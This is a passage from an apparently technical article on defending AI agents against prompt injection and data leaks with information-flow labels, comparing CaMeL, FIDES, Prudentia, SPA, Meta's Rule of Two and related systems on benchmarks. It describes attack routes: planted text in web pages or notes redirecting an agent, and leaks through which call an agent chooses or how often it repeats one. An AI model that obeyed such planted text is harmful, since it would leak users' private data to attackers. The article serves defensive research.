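| Page first | Fetch the airline's page | Anyone | The site's operator and others | Allowed | Anyone; untrusted |
| Page first | Read the mail | Anyone | Mail provider | Allowed | User and mail provider; untrusted |

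An agent can make the same fetch, with the same tool name and URL, before or after it reads the mail. If it fetches the page first, the request can't contain anything from the mail. If it reads the mail first, software looking only at the context can't tell whether the mail influenced the fetch, so it has to stop the call or ask the user.

Planted text on the page could still make the agent search the mail for passwords. No outsider would see that search or its result, and the observer check would stop every later fetch. The agent's answer needs the same check if the application loads images from outside sites. Girrens and Wang treat the user's screen as a destination with its own policy and black out any item that breaks it. If the user then asked the agent to book an extra bag, the steering check would require approval, because both the page and the mail contain outsiders' text.

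Software can often do the outside reads before it reads private data. It can't if the user writes "my airline" and the airline's name appears only in a confirmation email. The fetch then has to reveal something from the email, and the best the software can do is show the user the URL and ask for approval.

### When private data chooses the address

A single label on the whole context is stricter than necessary. When the agent reads the mail first, the URL still comes from the user's request, and the agent would fetch it whatever the mail contained. A system that labels each value separately can treat the URL as public and the mail as private, and allow the fetch.

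Labeling only the arguments isn't enough, though, because an agent can also leak private data through its choice of which call to make (the selection channel). In the earlier example of the two links and the divorce lawyer, both URLs are fixed and public, so a check on the arguments finds nothing private, even though the agent's choice between them depends on the inbox.

Girrens and Wang close this channel by giving the decision a label of its own:

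label of a step = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

The λ terms are the labels of the arguments, ⊔ merges labels, and pc (for "program counter") is the label of the decisions that led to the step. In the divorce example, the condition is private, so pc is private in both branches. Both fetches then count as private, and the software rejects the plan.

Loops need the same treatment. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that fetches one fixed address a secret number of times, so anyone with the access log can learn the number by counting the fetches. One of their remedies is to block state-changing calls in such a loop or ask the user to confirm them. Read literally, this wouldn't cover their example, because a fetch isn't meant to change state. Their proposed limit on repetitions would at least reduce the leak.

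Software can analyze decisions in this way only if the plan exists before the model reads private data. Once a model has read the inbox, anything in it may have influenced the model's next choice, and software can't separate the affected calls from the others. If the model instead writes out every step from the request alone, and ordinary software follows the list exactly, the mail can't change which pages the agent opens. This amounts to Lampson's masking. A small leak can remain if the program stops when the mail tool fails, because the missing page fetch reveals the failure.

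### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind released CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models, a privileged one that sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined one that reads emails and web pages but can't call tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and never shows the results to the privileged model, so planted text can't add steps to it.

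Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he describes a flaw that CaMeL's developers found in it. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes plants text that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The plan is still correct, but the document goes to the attacker.

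CaMeL fixes this by attaching records of sources and permitted readers to every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy. In the example, the address came from notes that others can edit, so the interpreter can ask the user before sending.

Someone has to write each policy as a small Python function. In Willison's example, the policy always lets the agent read the latest email but lets it send email only to a trusted recipient. An agent that can also fetch web pages needs a policy to check that the site's operator is permitted to read every value in the URL. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees depend on these policies being correct and complete. A developer who assumed that reads need no policy would leave the fetch unprotected.

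Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit also used. CaMeL struggles with tasks whose steps aren't known in advance. If a user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the privileged model has to write the plan without seeing the email, so its program can handle only the requests that the model anticipated.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to keep more of the ordinary agent loop. The model still chooses each step after seeing earlier results, but the software hides any result that would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about it.

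The model can read a variable itself, but the context then takes on the variable's label. To limit this effect, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type such as yes or no. A developer may decide that a one-bit answer is safe for the main model to see even if it comes from an untrusted email, since one bit can't contain an instruction. This protects integrity better than confidentiality, because a secret can be a single bit.

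FIDES allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and it allows data to leave only if everyone who receives it has permission to read it. Costa and colleagues tested these policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Without policy checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o, compared with none when the checks were on.

That zero depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, which no real deployment can guarantee. The test is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right.

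The table shows the share of tasks that agents running OpenAI's o1 completed when nobody was attacking them.

| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks that require acting on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
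| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

FIDES regained much of the performance that the basic agent lost to the checks, but its own losses were largest on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The file is untrusted, so reading it blocks the payment. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the basic agent with the checks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they disclose nothing, so hiding results brought little benefit.

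Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't stop every leak. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only the data in a call. An observer who can see the sequence of calls may still learn something from the agent's decisions. Preventing that would mean banning any call with publicly visible effects after any call that may read secrets, which they consider too restrictive. For a web fetch, the visible effect is the log entry, so the ban would amount to applying the observer check to the whole context.

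The tests also left web fetches unrestricted. Costa and colleagues list policies for 27 tools, including one that posts a web page, but the list has no entry for reading one. They block messages that contain untrusted links, because a link can carry data out. They also note in their threat model that a web search can have publicly observable effects, so the omission is in the benchmark setup, not the theory. A developer who copied the list into an agent with web access would need to add an entry for the fetch tool.

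### Systems built in 2026

Several teams have since tried to recover the lost tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with an agent called Prudentia, which tells the model what the labels and policies are. The model can then avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking for approval. Adding labels raised that to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

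With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when both could ask for help (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed about half as many approvals. Fewer approval requests could reduce the fatigue seen in Anthropic's experiment with testers. That experiment contradicts Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that people would reject every malicious action they were asked to approve.

The researchers also tested Prudentia in a browser, where the agent could open an address or click a link only in a trusted context. This restricted reads more than in AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded. But the tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which don't require the agent to read strangers' text, so they couldn't show much of how the restriction makes the agent less useful.

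Girrens and Wang extended CaMeL's approach in SPA, which writes a complete plan and checks all its labels before any tool runs. With GPT-5.4 nano, planning in advance limited successful attacks to four out of 949 even without the label checks. Turning the checks on stopped those four, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA rejected about half the plans, usually because they passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input.

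The benchmark may undervalue label checks because it mostly tests whether planted text can redirect an agent, which fixing the plan already prevents. It is a weak test of the thefts that label checks are meant to stop, such as a correct plan that sends data to an address an attacker supplied. The checks do interfere with ordinary work, though, because many tasks involve acting on something an outsider wrote.

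SPA stops when its software rejects a plan, so that the model can't keep revising a bad plan until one passes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an extension to CaMeL that lets the model try again a limited number of times. The extension checks every path through a plan before any tool runs and, if the plan could break a rule, gives the model an example of how. The checks run before the agent has read any outside text, so an email or web page can't influence the revision. If a rule has a gap, though, the retries give the model several chances to find it.

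CaMeLoT's rules can cover the order of events, such as requiring approval before a security agent disconnects a computer. A rule in the same notation could forbid external fetches after a private read. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks similar rules while the agent runs, using a trusted history of the session.

They also tested agents that could read a customer's records and public data but had no permission to write. With small and medium-sized Qwen models, attacks through planted text still succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% without the guard. Removing write permission also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because many of those tasks needed writes. The rate didn't change for the telecom tasks, which needed no writes.

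### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for developers who don't want to label data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval.

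The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but its last property also includes changes of state, so it covers damage as well as theft. It keeps one yes-or-no label per property for the whole session. It can therefore prevent a selection leak that a check on argument text would miss, but only if the developer classes a web fetch as external communication rather than as a harmless read.

In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private information, so it has the first two properties. To avoid the third, Meta suggests asking the user to confirm actions and letting the agent open only URLs from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. But the agent can still leak data by choosing among ready-made links if the developer treats search results as a trusted source and an attacker's pages appear in them.

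Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent can begin with web access and no private data, then make a "one-way switch" to internal systems with outside communication disabled. This is the page-first order from the baggage example. The switch has to be one-way because private data stays in the context after the agent has finished using it.

The rule is too coarse to separate some safe actions from risky ones. Sending a document to a colleague who already has access to it counts as external communication, just like sending it to a stranger. Labeling each document with its permitted readers would distinguish the two cases. The rule also permits an agent with private data and web access as long as it reads nothing untrustworthy, so it doesn't prevent accidental leaks. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

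### Labels that only rise

Every merge keeps the context's restrictions or adds to them. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call fails because the context is too private or too untrusted, no further read can make that call succeed. An assistant that reads one confidential email in the morning could not look up a train time that afternoon in the same session.

Starting a new session clears the context, but the user has to explain the task again. APPA instead lets an agent open a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the context and does the risky reading. The branch can return only a value from a fixed list, and the main context keeps its old labels. For example, a branch could read a supplier's email and return "approved" or "rejected". Planted text could still make the branch return the wrong answer, so every answer on the list should be safe to receive.

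Hiding private data in variables could have a similar benefit. If the model never sees the mail, it can keep browsing without being able to leak it. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was private, so their results don't show how many tasks an agent could complete this way.

Labels also have to outlast the session if the agent has a memory. FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026). If the agent saved a private fact during that run, the next session could load it into a context labelled public. *MemLineage* stores the label with each memory and signs both, so that nobody can change the label unnoticed. An assistant such as the one in the Memory Heist should start a session with a private label if its context already contains memories.

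### Wrong labels

A wrong label can let data leak or block useful work, and software has few ways to detect the error. Costa and colleagues assumed that the readers of an email were its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it with other people. A document labeled as readable by a whole company may contain a paragraph that its author pasted from a private file.

APPA marks results from unlabeled tools as unknown, because treating them all as public would leak data and treating them all as secret would stop most work. The agent can continue until a call depends on a missing label. APPA then requests the label from approved software, and blocks the call if none can supply it.

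A tool's label can also be wrong for a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party in the same call. The observer check passes because the context contains nothing private before the call. Software should therefore merge the label of the data the tool is expected to read into the context's label before checking the recipients. An ordinary web fetch doesn't have this problem, because the request leaves before the result arrives.

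Correct labels don't guarantee correct decisions either. In one banking test, the user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transaction descriptions from the model because they were untrusted. The model received only the amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password. No policy stopped the change because the context was still trusted.

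### Who may lower a label

An agent can act on a stranger's email only if someone can relax the email's label. Relaxing a label can mean endorsement, which makes untrusted data trusted, or declassification, which lets more people read private data. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten approvals, but a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email also approves whatever that instruction leads to.

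Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each call. APPA ties an approval to one exact call, including its arguments, so permission to send a booking number to one airline can't be reused for another site. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* asks the data's owner, who may not be the person using the agent, but only when its software finds that a real decision is needed.

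The model shouldn't be able to lower a label, since planted text could cause it to do so. FIDES makes a limited exception, called robust declassification, which lets some tools disclose data to people the label excludes if the decision to disclose came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. This is reasonable when a user asks the agent to send a file to somebody new.

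It is less suitable for web searches and fetches, because users rarely see the arguments of these calls and, as *MosaicLeaks* showed, agents can disclose private facts even when there is no attacker. An agent that handles confidential documents should therefore pass the observer check before every external read, even if everything in its context is trusted.
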